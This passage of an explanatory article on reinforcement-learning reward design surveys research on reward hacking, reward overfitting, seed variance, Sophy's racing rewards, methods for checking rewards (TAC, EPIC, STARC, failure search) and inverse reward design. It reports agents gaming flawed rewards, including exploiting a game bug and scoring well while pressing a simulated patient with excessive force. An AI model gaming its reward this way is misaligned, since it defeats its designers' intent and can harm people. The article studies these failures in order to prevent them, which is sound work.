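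Greater capability sometimes helped. Larger Riverraid networks trained to survive without shooting flew better and earned more of the true reward, although some agents exploited a bug that stopped the plane at the start. The insulin result depends on what counts as the true reward. Larger networks reduced the patient's risk but used more insulin, and Pan and colleagues graded them on cost. Because the researchers chose the flaws deliberately, their rate of five failures in nine is not an estimate of how often ordinary rewards fail.

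### Rewards fitted to one algorithm

Designers can also adjust a reward until it suits the algorithm they are using. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) watched 30 people do this with a version of Singh and colleagues' hungry and thirsty creature. The participants came from four American research universities. Most were doctoral students, and all had at least passed a course that covered reinforcement learning in depth. In a one-hour session, each participant chose a learning algorithm, its settings and the four numbers in the creature's reward, aiming as before to keep it fed for as many steps as possible.

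The available algorithms could all learn from a reward that simply counted those steps, but 97% of participants added guidance. On average, each participant tried 4.1 different rewards. The researchers then retrained the creature on every reward a participant had tried, using three standard algorithms. They counted a final choice as overfitted if a reward the participant had rejected did much better with at least one of the algorithms. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least when food and water were close together, 15 (68%) had overfitted their reward by this measure.

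A more basic error affected 16 of the 30 final rewards (53%). In at least one arrangement of food and water, the best policy under these rewards did not keep the creature as well fed as possible. With food and water in neighbouring corners, 25 rewards were valid, but only 14 were with them in opposite corners. One participant's reward gave the creature 0.5 a step for being hungry but not thirsty and 1 for being neither. The creature has a 0.1 chance at each step of becoming thirsty again on its way to the food. If the food is three steps from the water, it arrives able to eat about 73% of the time (0.9³). If the food is nine steps away, this falls to 39%, and the creature earns more under that reward by staying near the water and collecting 0.5 a step.

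The program chose a new arrangement each time a participant trained a creature, and four of the 12 possible arrangements put food and water in opposite corners. Three tests would therefore have about a 30% chance, or (2/3)³, of including none of those four. Of the 30 participants, 83% also scored situations at some point by how good they seemed, without working out what the creature could collect by staying in them, while 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate.

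Booth and colleagues also tested 5,196 rewards without human designers. They ranked the rewards by how well the creature did over the whole of training, then lowered the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked them again. The rank correlation was 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Ignoring ties, the two rankings agreed on about 53.5% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Because the measure covers all of training, a reward could also rank low because it taught the right behaviour slowly. The world was tiny, so the figures may not carry over to robots, but robot designers have many more numbers to adjust.

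### Variation between training runs

Training runs with the same reward and algorithm can still differ, as the simulated humanoids' did, because they start from different random seeds, the numbers that determine a network's initial weights and the random actions it tries. One of Booth and colleagues' rewards averaged 232,055 points over ten runs with an algorithm called DDQN and 107 with another called A2C. When they ran each algorithm 30 more times with that reward, the ranges they reported centred on about 139,000 and 15,000. The gap between the algorithms was still large, but it had nearly halved. A designer who chooses a reward for its striking result should therefore expect a less striking one when the test is repeated.

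Training time can depend heavily on the random seed. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes Gran Turismo Sophy, an agent trained to race in a PlayStation game. On one track, all 15 seeds eventually produced laps faster than the best human players'. Most did so within 10 days, but the slowest took 25. A designer who had started with that seed and stopped after 10 days might have rejected a reward that worked.

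The formula for rare failures also applies to random seeds. If five seeds all succeed, up to 45% of seeds could still fail. If 15 succeed, up to 18% could. A referee in Nature's *Peer Review File* called the three seeds in the original Sophy manuscript "simply too few" and asked for about 8 to 16. Several comparisons in the published paper use five.

Repeating training with different random seeds is more important when the claim is about the reward, or when engineers will retrain the robot later. If they plan to use the exact policy they tested, only that policy has to work.

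### Gran Turismo Sophy between two races

Sophy also shows how quickly a test result can go out of date. Its main reward was the distance it advanced along the track. With this reward alone, it could learn to follow a fast opponent instead of risking a collision by passing. Wurman and colleagues therefore added a bonus for gaining ground on nearby cars and an equal penalty for losing it. The equal penalty kept Sophy from gaining extra reward by passing the same car repeatedly. Other terms penalised leaving the track, hitting walls and, on two of the three tracks, letting the tyres slip.

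Sportsmanship was harder to put into numbers. Racing stewards tolerate some contact and judge fault from the context, but the game told Sophy only that a collision had happened. When the researchers tried to model blame more accurately, stewards and test drivers found the resulting policies much too aggressive. The researchers settled on penalising every collision, whoever caused it. A further penalty for hitting a car from behind grew with the square of the difference in velocity:

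$$-\sum_i c_i\,\mathbf{1}[\text{car } i \text{ is ahead}]\;\lVert v - v_i\rVert^2$$

Here $c_i$ is 1 if Sophy has collided with car $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $v$ and $v_i$ are the velocities of the two cars. On Sarthe, the fastest track, a larger penalty for all collisions made Sophy timid. The researchers instead added a penalty for collisions they considered unsporting, such as sideswiping another car on a straight.

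On 2 July 2021, Sophy won all three time trials against top players, but in the team races four copies of it lost to four human drivers by 86 points to 70. A designer who had tested only lap times would have seen no problem. A peer reviewer noticed three Sophy cars falling behind while they raced each other, and suggested that the passing reward covered too short a time, which may explain part of the loss. The discount factor in the published settings is 0.9896, which at ten actions per second gives a horizon of about ten seconds. An experienced driver may follow a rival for much longer before trying to pass.

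For the rematch on 21 October, Wurman and colleagues changed the training programme, enlarged the network, improved the practice opponents and made what they describe as small changes to the inputs and rewards. Sophy won 104 to 52. Because they made these changes together, the result does not show how much the new reward contributed. They had also saved thousands of policies and selected among them using simulated races, a human committee and test drivers, so the public races were the last in a long series of tests.

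Even the winning version had trouble racing against people. A group of Sophy cars could get through the first bends at Sarthe fairly smoothly, but starts against human drivers were chaotic. The researchers tried many variations of the reward to get acceptable starts, and in October they used a separate policy for the first 2,100 metres. The Sophy car that started in front still collided with a human driver and fell to last place before recovering to win. In that race, Sophy received two penalties for excessive contact and the human drivers received one.

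The human drivers also improved. In July, Valerio Gallo's best lap on one track was 114.466 seconds, against Sophy's 114.249. After racing against a recording of Sophy's lap, he got his time down to 114.181. The July comparison was fair at the time, but Sophy's winning lap would soon have been too slow to beat him.

### Testing again after every revision

Sophy's improvement is some evidence that designers can arrive at a good reward by testing it, fixing what goes wrong and testing again, and few designers would give up the practice. But more tests may not be enough, because the results become less informative if designers keep using them to choose the next reward.

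Suppose a designer tries ten rewards, each of which produces a policy that fails in 10% of runs. The designer tests each policy in 20 runs and keeps one that never fails. Each policy has a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of passing, but the chance that at least one of the ten passes is 73%. The designer would probably find a policy with a perfect test record, even though it is no better than the rest. That policy would have only a 12% chance of passing another 20 runs.

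Designers can allow for luck of this kind fairly easily. If they give each of ten policies 300 new runs, they can divide the 5% error rate by ten, and the upper bound on the failure rate of a policy with no failures rises only from 1% to 1.75%. It is harder to correct for a designer who reuses the same scenarios and adds a reward term for each failure. Someone who tuned the creature's reward with food and water in neighbouring corners could make the reward work perfectly there without discovering what happens when food and water are in opposite corners. New scenarios can reveal this, but once the designer changes the reward in response to them, they too become part of the design process.

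*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, a recent paper on automated reward design, tested 30 design choices, some new and some from earlier methods, across nine tasks. Only four of the choices clearly helped. The researchers then tuned their own method on four robot-arm tasks, trying 24 configurations. The tuned method did better than the one they had started from, and the overall ranking of methods held when they left out the four tuning tasks and every other task used during development. Repeated revision can therefore produce improvements that carry over to other tasks, but showing this required tasks outside the tuning set.

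Testing on new tasks does not help if every test uses the same faulty measure. In that study, a policy for scratching a simulated patient's itch scored well on the benchmark's reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms. More runs graded by that reward could have kept scoring well. The researchers caught the problem with a separate reward that reflects what patients would prefer.

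### When one test is enough

A single failure can be enough to reject a policy, but accepting a policy after one round of tests is reasonable only when the tests cover nearly everything the robot will encounter. For example, an arm in a fenced cell might move identical parts between two trays. If engineers test the real arm, keep its policy fixed and count dropped parts directly, they can learn most of what they need to know from 300 successful runs, at least until the motors wear or somebody changes the parts. In the creature's world, a designer could test all 12 arrangements.

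How much testing is enough also depends on how much harm a failure does. If a dropped part costs 50 cents, a failure rate of 1% costs an average of half a cent per run, and further testing may not be worth the money. For a robot that lifts patients out of bed, the same 300 runs would be far too few.

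## How can a designer check a reward for mistakes?

Training a policy is a slow way to check a reward, and Booth and colleagues found that the result can depend on the algorithm. Some checks need no training. A reward function is a formula, so a designer can calculate the return of any trajectory they can describe, including one that no robot has followed. If a bad trajectory has a higher return than a good one, the reward is flawed, whichever algorithm optimises it.

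### Comparing a crash with staying parked

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox and his co-authors set out eight checks and applied them to rewards from 19 published papers on self-driving cars. They examined ten of the papers closely, mostly by corresponding with the researchers. Four checks are for definite faults: unsafe guidance terms, trajectories ranked in the wrong order, a tolerance for risk that people would reject, and loopholes. The other four are for warning signs: a missing outcome, an outcome that counts twice, tuning by trial and error, and an incomplete description of the problem.

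To check whether each reward ranked outcomes correctly, they compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Presumably everyone would prefer the parked car. They could calculate the returns for nine of the ten rewards, and seven of those nine gave the crash a higher return. This can easily happen when a reward includes points for progress. If a car earns 1 point for each percent of the trip and loses 10 for crashing, a crash halfway earns 50 − 10 = 40, while parking earns nothing.

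A car trained on such a reward will not necessarily crash, because finishing the trip earns more than crashing. The flaw matters when the car cannot drive safely, for example on an icy road, where it would still earn more by setting off than by staying parked.

The loophole check starts from bad behaviour that a designer has seen or imagined. The designer makes the smallest change to the trajectory that removes it, then compares the returns of the original and changed trajectories. For the robot that stepped back and forth in the corridor, this comparison shows that the reward encouraged the loop.

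### How much risk does a reward accept?

A reward can put crashing, parking and arriving in the right order and still encourage reckless driving. Suppose arriving is worth 100, crashing −10 and staying parked 0. If the car crashes with probability $q$ and otherwise arrives, driving and parking have equal expected returns when

$$100(1-q) - 10q = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad q = \frac{100}{110} \approx 0.91$$

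The reward therefore favours driving until the chance of a crash exceeds about 91%. A break-even point of one crash in 100,000 trips would require a penalty of about 10 million.

Knox and his co-authors converted the break-even points of the nine published rewards into kilometres per collision and compared them with estimates for American drivers. Even under the strictest reward, driving would beat parking for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk driver aged 16 or 17. (One of the nine came from a racing video game, so real-world safety standards don't apply to it.)

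These figures leave out discounting, although nearly all the papers used it in training. If the trip in the example takes 1,000 steps, the crash comes at step 500 and the discount factor is 0.99, the break-even probability falls from 91% to about 6%, because the crash comes sooner than the arrival and is discounted less. A 6% chance of crashing is still far too dangerous, but the size of the change shows why designers should repeat the calculation with the discount factor they use in training.

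One objection is that a realistic penalty for crashing could stop the car from learning. With a penalty of 10 million, a beginner that crashes on one trip in five loses about 2 million per trip on average, so it does better by staying parked and gets no practice. Knox and his co-authors suggest starting with a policy that already drives reasonably well, or with a small penalty that rises to its true value as the car improves.

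Trial and error may help explain why the published penalties were so low. Eight teams told Knox and his co-authors how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had adjusted the terms or weights until the algorithm learned a satisfactory policy. A designer who works this way has a reason to lower any penalty that keeps the car from moving. Knox and his co-authors accept such tuning for guidance terms kept separate from the main reward, and they accept changes to the main reward if watching the robot has changed the designer's understanding of the task.

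### Comparing a person's ranking with the reward's

These comparisons use a few trajectories that the designer makes up. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, extended the idea to a longer list. A person ranks a set of trajectories, the reward function ranks them by return, and the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient measures how well the two rankings agree:

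$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

Here $P$ is the number of pairs that the two rankings order the same way, and $Q$ is the number they order in opposite ways. $X_0$ is the number of pairs that tie only under the reward, and $Y_0$ is the number that tie only in the person's ranking. The coefficient is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement. Potential-based shaping does not change the coefficient if runs never end and the trajectories in each pair start from the same state.

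In the researchers' example, a safe drive returns 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A fourth option, a gamble, ends in a crash one time in ten and a safe drive otherwise, so its expected return is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. The reward therefore ranks the gamble above parking, while most people would prefer parking. The two rankings agree on five of the six pairs of options and disagree on one, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

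Without the gamble, the coefficient would be 1. It would also be 1 for the reward that makes a 91% chance of crashing acceptable, because that reward also ranks the three certain outcomes correctly. The coefficient can show that a reward weighs risk wrongly only if the list includes risky options, and a video of a single run cannot show how likely a crash was.

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 people who work with reinforcement learning. Participants chose one reward from each pair for a version of Singh and colleagues' hungry and thirsty creature, and could consult a ranking of 12 trajectories. They picked the reward that trained better policies 65% of the time without the coefficient and 93% of the time with it. The creature's true score was used both to rank the trajectories and to judge the policies, so the test did not show how the coefficient performs when an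 expert's ranking contains mistakes.

Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, gave 11 practitioners the harder task of setting eight weights in the reward for a simulated spacecraft that lands between two flags. They worked from 15 pairs of clips, and one of the researchers had already chosen the better landing in each pair. Everyone could see the return that their weights gave each clip. Six also saw the coefficient, and policies trained on their final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five.

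The researchers report this difference as statistically significant, but it rests on very few people. The standard error in the group without the coefficient was also 20 percentage points, which is possible with five people only if one person's reward succeeded almost every time and the others almost never. The coefficient also saved little work, since participants who saw it adjusted their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 times for the others.

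To automate the adjustment, the researchers replaced the count of agreeing pairs with a smooth approximation, which they call Soft-TAC:

$$\tilde\sigma = \mathbb{E}\Big[\,y\,\tanh\big(\alpha\,(G_1 - G_2)\big)\Big]$$

$G_1$ and $G_2$ are the returns of the two trajectories in a pair, and $y$ is 1 if the person prefers the first and −1 if they prefer the second. The function $\tanh$ rises smoothly from −1 to 1, more steeply when $\alpha$ is larger. A small change in the weights usually leaves the count of agreeing pairs unchanged but slightly changes this average, so an algorithm can improve the weights step by step.

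In the landing task, agents trained on rewards learned this way succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 50% for a standard method of learning from preferences and 100% for the task's own reward. The difference between 70% and 50% was not statistically significant. In Gran Turismo, the method used comparisons of lap times to raise the weight on progress from 1 to 7, which cut the average best lap from 276.0 to 270.7 seconds.

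Because $\tanh$ is nearly flat for large differences, Soft-TAC mostly ignores any preference that the current reward gets badly wrong. This helps when the person made a mistake, but the designer could miss a useful warning if the person noticed something that none of the reward's terms measures. The designer also needs to check the learned reward against new comparisons.

### The distance between two rewards

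A designer may also want to compare two reward functions directly, for instance to check whether a simplified version still describes the same task. Comparing their numbers can mislead, because doubling every reward or adding potential-based shaping changes the numbers but not the best policy. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduced a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) that ignores such changes.

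The first step removes any shaping from each reward function:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

Here $S$ and $S'$ are random states and $A$ is a random action. The averages in this formula cancel whatever potential-based shaping has added. The second step calculates the correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted rewards over a sample of transitions, and converts it to a distance:

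$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for exactly opposite ones.

EPIC can reveal differences between rewards that a test run would miss. In a small grid world, Gleave and colleagues compared two rewards that have the same best policy if every move succeeds. If the robot sometimes slips, one of the rewards makes a longer, safer route worthwhile. Someone who trained a robot only where it never slipped could conclude that the two rewards were equivalent, but the EPIC distance between them is 0.27.

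The researchers also tested whether EPIC predicts what a robot will learn. They used several methods to learn a reward from data in a maze where a point has to go around a wall to reach a goal. They then measured each learned reward's distance from the true one and trained new policies on each learned reward, both in the original maze and in one with the wall moved. They also wrote a reward called Mirage, which matches the true reward everywhere except at one distant spot, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal. In the table, returns closer to zero are better.

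| Reward | Distance, random runs | Distance, expert runs | Distance, both kinds of run | True return, original maze | True return, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Inferred from demonstrations, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
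| Inferred from demonstrations, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Except for Mirage, rewards with small distances produced good policies and those with large distances produced bad ones, even after the wall moved. A rollout test could have been misleading here. The policies learned alongside the two rewards inferred from demonstrations did well in the original maze, with returns of −5.4 and −5.1. Only new policies trained from scratch on those rewards failed.

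The result for Mirage depended heavily on which runs were sampled. The expert never went near the distant spot, so on expert runs Mirage looked identical to the true reward. The measured distance between the two rewards was large only for a mixture of expert and random runs, which went around the wall and then strayed from the goal. Training on Mirage encourages a policy to find the spot that the expert runs missed.

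Gleave and colleagues prove that a small enough distance limits how much true return a robot can lose by optimising the wrong reward, but the limit is loose:

$$J_A(\pi_A^*) - J_A(\pi_B^*) \;\le\; \frac{16K\,\lVert R_A\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D$$

The left side is the return lost under reward $A$ by using the best policy for reward $B$. $\lVert R_A\rVert_2$ is the typical size of the rewards, and $K$ is large if the best policies often make transitions that are rare in the sample. In a world with ten states, four actions, predictable moves and a fixed start, $K$ is 400 if the sample covers all 400 conceivable transitions equally. If every reward in this world is 1 or −1, the formula improves on the obvious limit of $2/(1-\gamma)$ only when the distance is below about 0.0003.

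In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) attribute part of the weakness to EPIC ignoring the world's dynamics. Their alternative measure accounts for them and gives stronger guarantees. Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random worlds, its correlation with lost return was 0.856, compared with 0.778 for EPIC. However, the STARC measure is harder to estimate for continuous movement. With a simulated arm, the estimated distance between two equivalent rewards was 0.90 instead of zero, although they still ranked as closer than any of the unrelated or opposite ones.

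The main obstacle for a robot designer is that these distances require a second reward for comparison, and the intended objective may not be written down. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing rewards learned by different methods, because rewards that agree are more likely to be right. But if all of them leave out the same concern, the comparison won't reveal the omission.

### Asking about trajectories that never happened

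Collecting trajectories to rank, especially bad ones, can be expensive or dangerous. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, make up the trajectories instead. Two language models, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator, together produce a short list of measurable features and an estimated range for each. A program then generates each trajectory by picking a random total for every feature.

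In the pandemic example, the choice might be between few critical cases under a long, strict lockdown and more cases under looser rules. The program selects the pairs of outcomes on which the candidate rewards disagree most, a person chooses the better outcome in each pair, and the program fits the weights to those choices. This resembles the indifference calculation but covers several trade-offs at once.

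The researchers tried the method on Pan and colleagues' traffic, pandemic and insulin tasks. For an insulin reward that prioritised health, having a language model write the reward directly from a realistic description gave a Trajectory Alignment Coefficient of 0.27. Having a language model use the description to answer the comparisons gave 0.85. For a traffic reward that balanced speed against safe distances, even a very detailed description gave only 0.17 with direct writing and 0.20 with comparisons.

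No people answered the comparisons, so it is unclear whether they could judge invented trajectories, some of which are physically impossible. The test trajectories also came from policies that were learning the true reward. Such policies are unlikely to block an on-ramp, for example, so a reward could score well on their trajectories and still encourage blocking. The researchers did not train policies on the new rewards to check for this.

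### Searching for failures in a trained policy

Once designers have a policy, they can search for conditions in which it fails instead of testing it at random. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) did this in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* with a simulated car and a simulated humanoid. They searched for track shapes that made the car hit a wall and starting postures from which the humanoid fell while trying to stand.

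Good policies fail too rarely to provide many examples to learn from. The researchers therefore used records from earlier in training, when the policies were worse, to train a neural network that predicts the chance of failure from the starting conditions. The search draws many possible starting conditions, runs the policy from those with the highest predicted chance of failure, and repeats this until the policy fails.

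For the typical humanoid policy, random testing needed about 110,000 runs to find one fall, and the search needed 33. To have a 95% chance of seeing the humanoid fall at least once, a random tester would need about 330,000 runs, more than the 300,000 used to train it. For the car, random testing needed about 1,000 runs to find a failure, and the search needed 5.

Testing mostly difficult starts exaggerates the failure rate, but designers can correct for this by weighting each failure by $p(x)/q(x)$, where $p(x)$ is the normal probability of start $x$ and $q(x)$ is its probability in the tests. Suppose 1% of starts are difficult, the robot fails on 1% of those, and it never fails otherwise. Its true failure rate is one in 10,000, so 10,000 random runs would produce about one failure. If half of the 10,000 tests use difficult starts, the robot fails about 50 times, and each failure has a weight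 of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. The estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.02/10,000, which is still one in 10,000 but is based on about 50 failures instead of one.

The method assumes that the final policy fails in similar ways to earlier ones. This is plausible for a humanoid losing its balance, but less so for reward hacking, since Pan and colleagues found failures that appeared only in more capable policies. The search also needs a definition of failure. It would have missed a car that blocks an on-ramp, because that car never hits a wall.

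### Mistakes that pass every check

Each check depends on something that the designer has to supply, as a few possible mistakes with the delivery robot show.

| Mistake | Check that can find it | What the designer has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty for slipping | Comparing or ranking trajectories | A run in which the robot slips |
| Penalty for slipping too small | Indifference calculation | An acceptable risk of slipping |
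| Endless reward for steps towards the goal | Comparing returns | A run that goes back and forth |
| A rewritten reward changes the best route | EPIC | Transitions on which the two versions differ |
| Rare falls from certain starting positions | Failure search | A definition of a fall and a range of starts |
| Simulated floor not slippery enough | None of these in simulation | Measurements or tests on the real floor |

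Problems that nobody has thought of are harder to catch. Suppose the delivery robot waits for the lift in a spot where wheelchair users need to turn. If the designers never thought of this, they will not invent a trajectory to test it, count it as a failure or include it in a reward for comparison. A person ranking videos might notice the problem even though no reward term measures it, and the coefficient would then fall. But that can happen only if one of the videos shows a wheelchair user and the person understands what is wrong.

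Videos made before people use a system also cannot show how people will adapt to it. For example, drivers began to speed when they had steering support.

Designers can reduce such omissions by asking more people. Knox and his co-authors list passengers, pedestrians, cyclists, residents and regulators among those with an interest in how a car drives. They also list outcomes such as fuel use, wear and passenger comfort. A wheelchair user who watched the delivery robot work for a morning might find a fault that its designers would miss even if they examined more trajectories of their own choosing.

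## Can a robot treat the written reward as evidence of what its designer wants?

Checking a reward mostly finds the mistakes that somebody thought to look for. To limit the damage from the rest, engineers can program a robot to treat its reward as uncertain in situations the designer did not consider. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to do this, in which the robot takes the written reward as evidence about the intended objective and interprets it in light of the settings the designer wrote it for.

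In their running example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She designs her reward with dirt paths and lawns in mind, and it works well on both. But it does not penalise lava, so a robot that maximises it may drive straight through any lava it meets. The same reward would have worked on dirt and grass whether or not Alice minded lava, and a program that has her training map can take this into account.

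### Inferring the intended weights

The method describes a trajectory $\xi$ by a list of features $\phi(\xi)$, such as how many squares of dirt, grass and lava it crosses. A reward function is a list of weights $w$, one per feature, and the total reward is $w^\top\phi(\xi)$. Alice writes the weights $\tilde w$, and the robot has to infer the weights $w$ that she intends.

The central assumption is that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour, by their own standards, in the training environment $\tilde M$. The probability that a designer who intends $w$ will write $\tilde w$ is

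$$P(\tilde w \mid w, \tilde M) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi\big)}{Z(w)}$$

$\tilde\phi$ is the average list of features that the robot produces in training when it follows $\tilde w$, so $w^\top\tilde\phi$ measures how good that behaviour is by the designer's real standards. The parameter $\beta$ measures how reliable the designer is. When $\beta$ is zero she picks rewards at random, and when it is very high she always picks one of the best. $Z(w)$ adds up the numerator over every reward she could have written, so that the probabilities sum to 1.

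Bayes' rule turns this around:

$$P(w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \;\propto\; \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi\big)}{Z(w)}\;P(w)$$

$P(w)$ is the prior, the robot's belief about the intended weights before it receives the written reward, and the left side is the posterior, its belief afterwards. The written numbers affect the posterior only through the behaviour they produce in training.

Suppose each dirt square is worth −1, and Alice's training map offers two routes to the target, one over six squares of dirt and one over four squares of grass. Under the robot's prior, a grass square is worth −1 or −3 and a lava square is worth −10, 0 or +10, with all six combinations equally likely. Alice could write any of the six as her reward function. She writes −3 for grass and 0 for lava, and the robot takes the dirt route.

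If grass really costs her 3, the dirt route is worth −6 and the grass route −12. With $\beta = 1$, the probability that she writes a reward leading to the dirt route is $e^{-6}/(e^{-6}+e^{-12})$, or 99.8%. If grass costs her only 1, the grass route is worth −4, and that probability falls to 12%. Seeing a reward that leads to the dirt route therefore raises the robot's probability that grass costs 3 from 50% to 89%.

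The map has no lava, so the lava count in $\tilde\phi$ is zero whatever Alice writes, and the lava weight drops out of both the numerator and $Z(w)$. Her reward is therefore equally likely under all three lava weights, and each keeps its prior probability of one third, even though she wrote 0 for lava.

### Planning for the worst case

On a new map, a shortcut crosses three squares of dirt and one of lava, while a detour crosses eight squares of dirt.

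| Intended lava weight | Value of the shortcut | Value of the detour |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −13 | −8 |
| 0 (as written) | −3 | −8 |
| +10 | 7 | −8 |
| Average of the three | −3 | −8 |
| Worst of the three | −13 | −8 |

A robot that follows the written reward literally takes the shortcut. So does one that maximises the average over the posterior, because the average lava weight is 0. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, planning for the average ignores the uncertainty that the inference has just measured. They instead draw a sample of weights from the posterior and choose the trajectory whose worst score is highest:

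$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi}\;\min_{w \in \text{sample}}\; w^\top\phi(\xi)$$

This robot takes the detour, although nobody told it that lava is dangerous.

The robot's caution depends on the prior, since the written reward provides no evidence about lava. If the prior allowed nothing worse than −4 for lava, the shortcut's worst value would be −7 and the robot would cross.

The choice of zero point also matters, because adding a constant to every feature can reverse a worst-case choice, although it makes no difference to a robot that maximises an average. Suppose the program scores both routes relative to the shortcut. The shortcut then always gets 0, while the detour gets −15 if lava is worth +10, so the cautious robot drives through the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared several reference points and found that the average behaviour from training worked best. In the example, that behaviour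 is the six-square dirt route, which is worth −6 under every lava weight, so the robot still takes the detour.

They also found it safer to look for the worst weights separately at each time step. Suppose a route crosses three dangerous kinds of terrain, and each sampled list of weights has an independent 10% chance of penalising each kind properly. Only about one list in a thousand will penalise all three properly, so a sample of 100 will probably not include one. The same sample will almost certainly include a suitable list for each terrain.

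### Approximating the normalising term

Without $Z(w)$, the inference would favour any weight that gives all behaviour a high reward. For example, if every sensible route ends at the target, a larger weight on the target raises $\exp(\beta w^\top\tilde\phi)$ however well or badly Alice chose her reward. Dividing by $Z(w)$ removes this advantage.

But $Z(w)$ covers every reward that Alice could have written, and the program must work out how the robot would behave under each. With ten features and ten possible values for each weight, the program has to solve ten billion planning problems.

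Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two shortcuts. The first draws a limited number of possible written rewards at random, plans for each, and adds up the results. The second replaces the sum over rewards with a sum over trajectories:

$$Z(w) \approx \left(\int \exp\big(w^\top\phi(\xi)\big)\,d\xi\right)^{\beta}$$

This amounts to the robot pretending that Alice demonstrated the training behaviour $\beta$ times and learning from those demonstrations. The robot imagines more demonstrations when the designer is more reliable.

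### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on generated grid maps called Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. They compared how often a literal robot and cautious robots using either approximation entered lava squares.

In the simplest test, the robot had a detector for each type of terrain, including lava, and the cautious robots avoided the lava. Another test imitated reward hacking. The robot had two sensors that always agreed in training, but on the test maps one sensor read lava as a target and the other read it as grass. Training gave no evidence about which sensor the reward should depend on, so the posterior included rewards that relied on each. A worst-case planner therefore prefers a target that both sensors read as a target, and the cautious robots went to those lava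 squares less often than the robot that took the written reward literally.

The researchers then removed the lava detector. The robot instead received 50 numbers for each square, whose typical values depended on the terrain. The researchers set rewards of 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and fitted a linear formula to 1,000 examples of these terrains. The formula gave lava an arbitrary score. The cautious robots still avoided lava, because weights that gave similar rewards for those three terrains could give very different rewards for lava.

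All the robots did much worse when the reward depended on a classifier that had labels only for dirt, grass and targets. It sometimes labelled a lava square as a target, and the literal robot went there. The inference also became harder, because the weights on the 50 numbers had to explain behaviour based on the classifier's labels.

These results show that the idea works in small worlds where the planner can find the best route exactly. They provide little evidence about real designers, because the researchers chose the written rewards themselves or generated them at random.

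### One reward for each environment

People did write the rewards in a later study. Designers usually adjust one reward until it works in all their test environments, and a change that fixes one environment often spoils another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, asked for a separate reward for each environment and combined them by multiplying the evidence:

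$$P(w \mid \tilde w_{1:N}, \tilde M_{1:N}) \;\propto\; P(w)\prod_{i=1}^{N} P(\tilde w_i \mid w, \tilde M_i)$$

Averaging the written numbers would not work. Suppose each square of dirt costs 1. On one map, Alice wants the robot to cross six squares of dirt rather than four of grass, and writes a grass cost of 10. On a second map, she wants it to cross two squares of grass rather than six of dirt, and writes a grass cost of 1. The average, 5.5, makes the robot take the wrong route on the second map. The route she wants on the first map shows only that grass should cost more than 1.5, and the one she wants on the second shows only that it should cost less than 3. The inference favours weights between these limits, which give the right route on both maps.

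Ratner and colleagues first tested this with 30 people from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Participants used sliders to set the reward weights for a robot on five grid maps, once with a separate reward for each map and once with a single reward for all five. The researchers measured regret, the true return the robot lost by planning from the participants' rewards, on 100 new maps. Separate rewards took less time and led to lower regret. Participants also rated them higher for speed and ease of use, with an average of 5.49 compared with 2.35 for the single reward.

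In the second study, 60 people set four weights for a simulated seven-jointed arm, which had to keep suitable distances from a person's head and torso, a vase and a table. The results were similar. Across the two studies, designing separate rewards took 51.4% less time on average and reduced regret by 69.8%.

The inference explains only part of the improvement. When Ratner and colleagues also applied it to the single reward, regret in the grid study fell, but separate rewards still did better, probably because each separate problem is easier. In follow-up studies, the advantage of separate rewards was clearest when each map contained three or four of the five terrains. When every map contained all five, the designer faced all the trade-offs each time, and the two methods did about equally well. Time savings were significant with five maps but not with three, seven or nine.

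Participants saw the path they had to reproduce, so they did not have to decide what they wanted. A professional designer would have to decide, and might gain less from the method. Ratner and colleagues also planned with the average of the posterior. This makes rewards easier to write, but it would not keep the robot out of lava if the average lava weight were 0.

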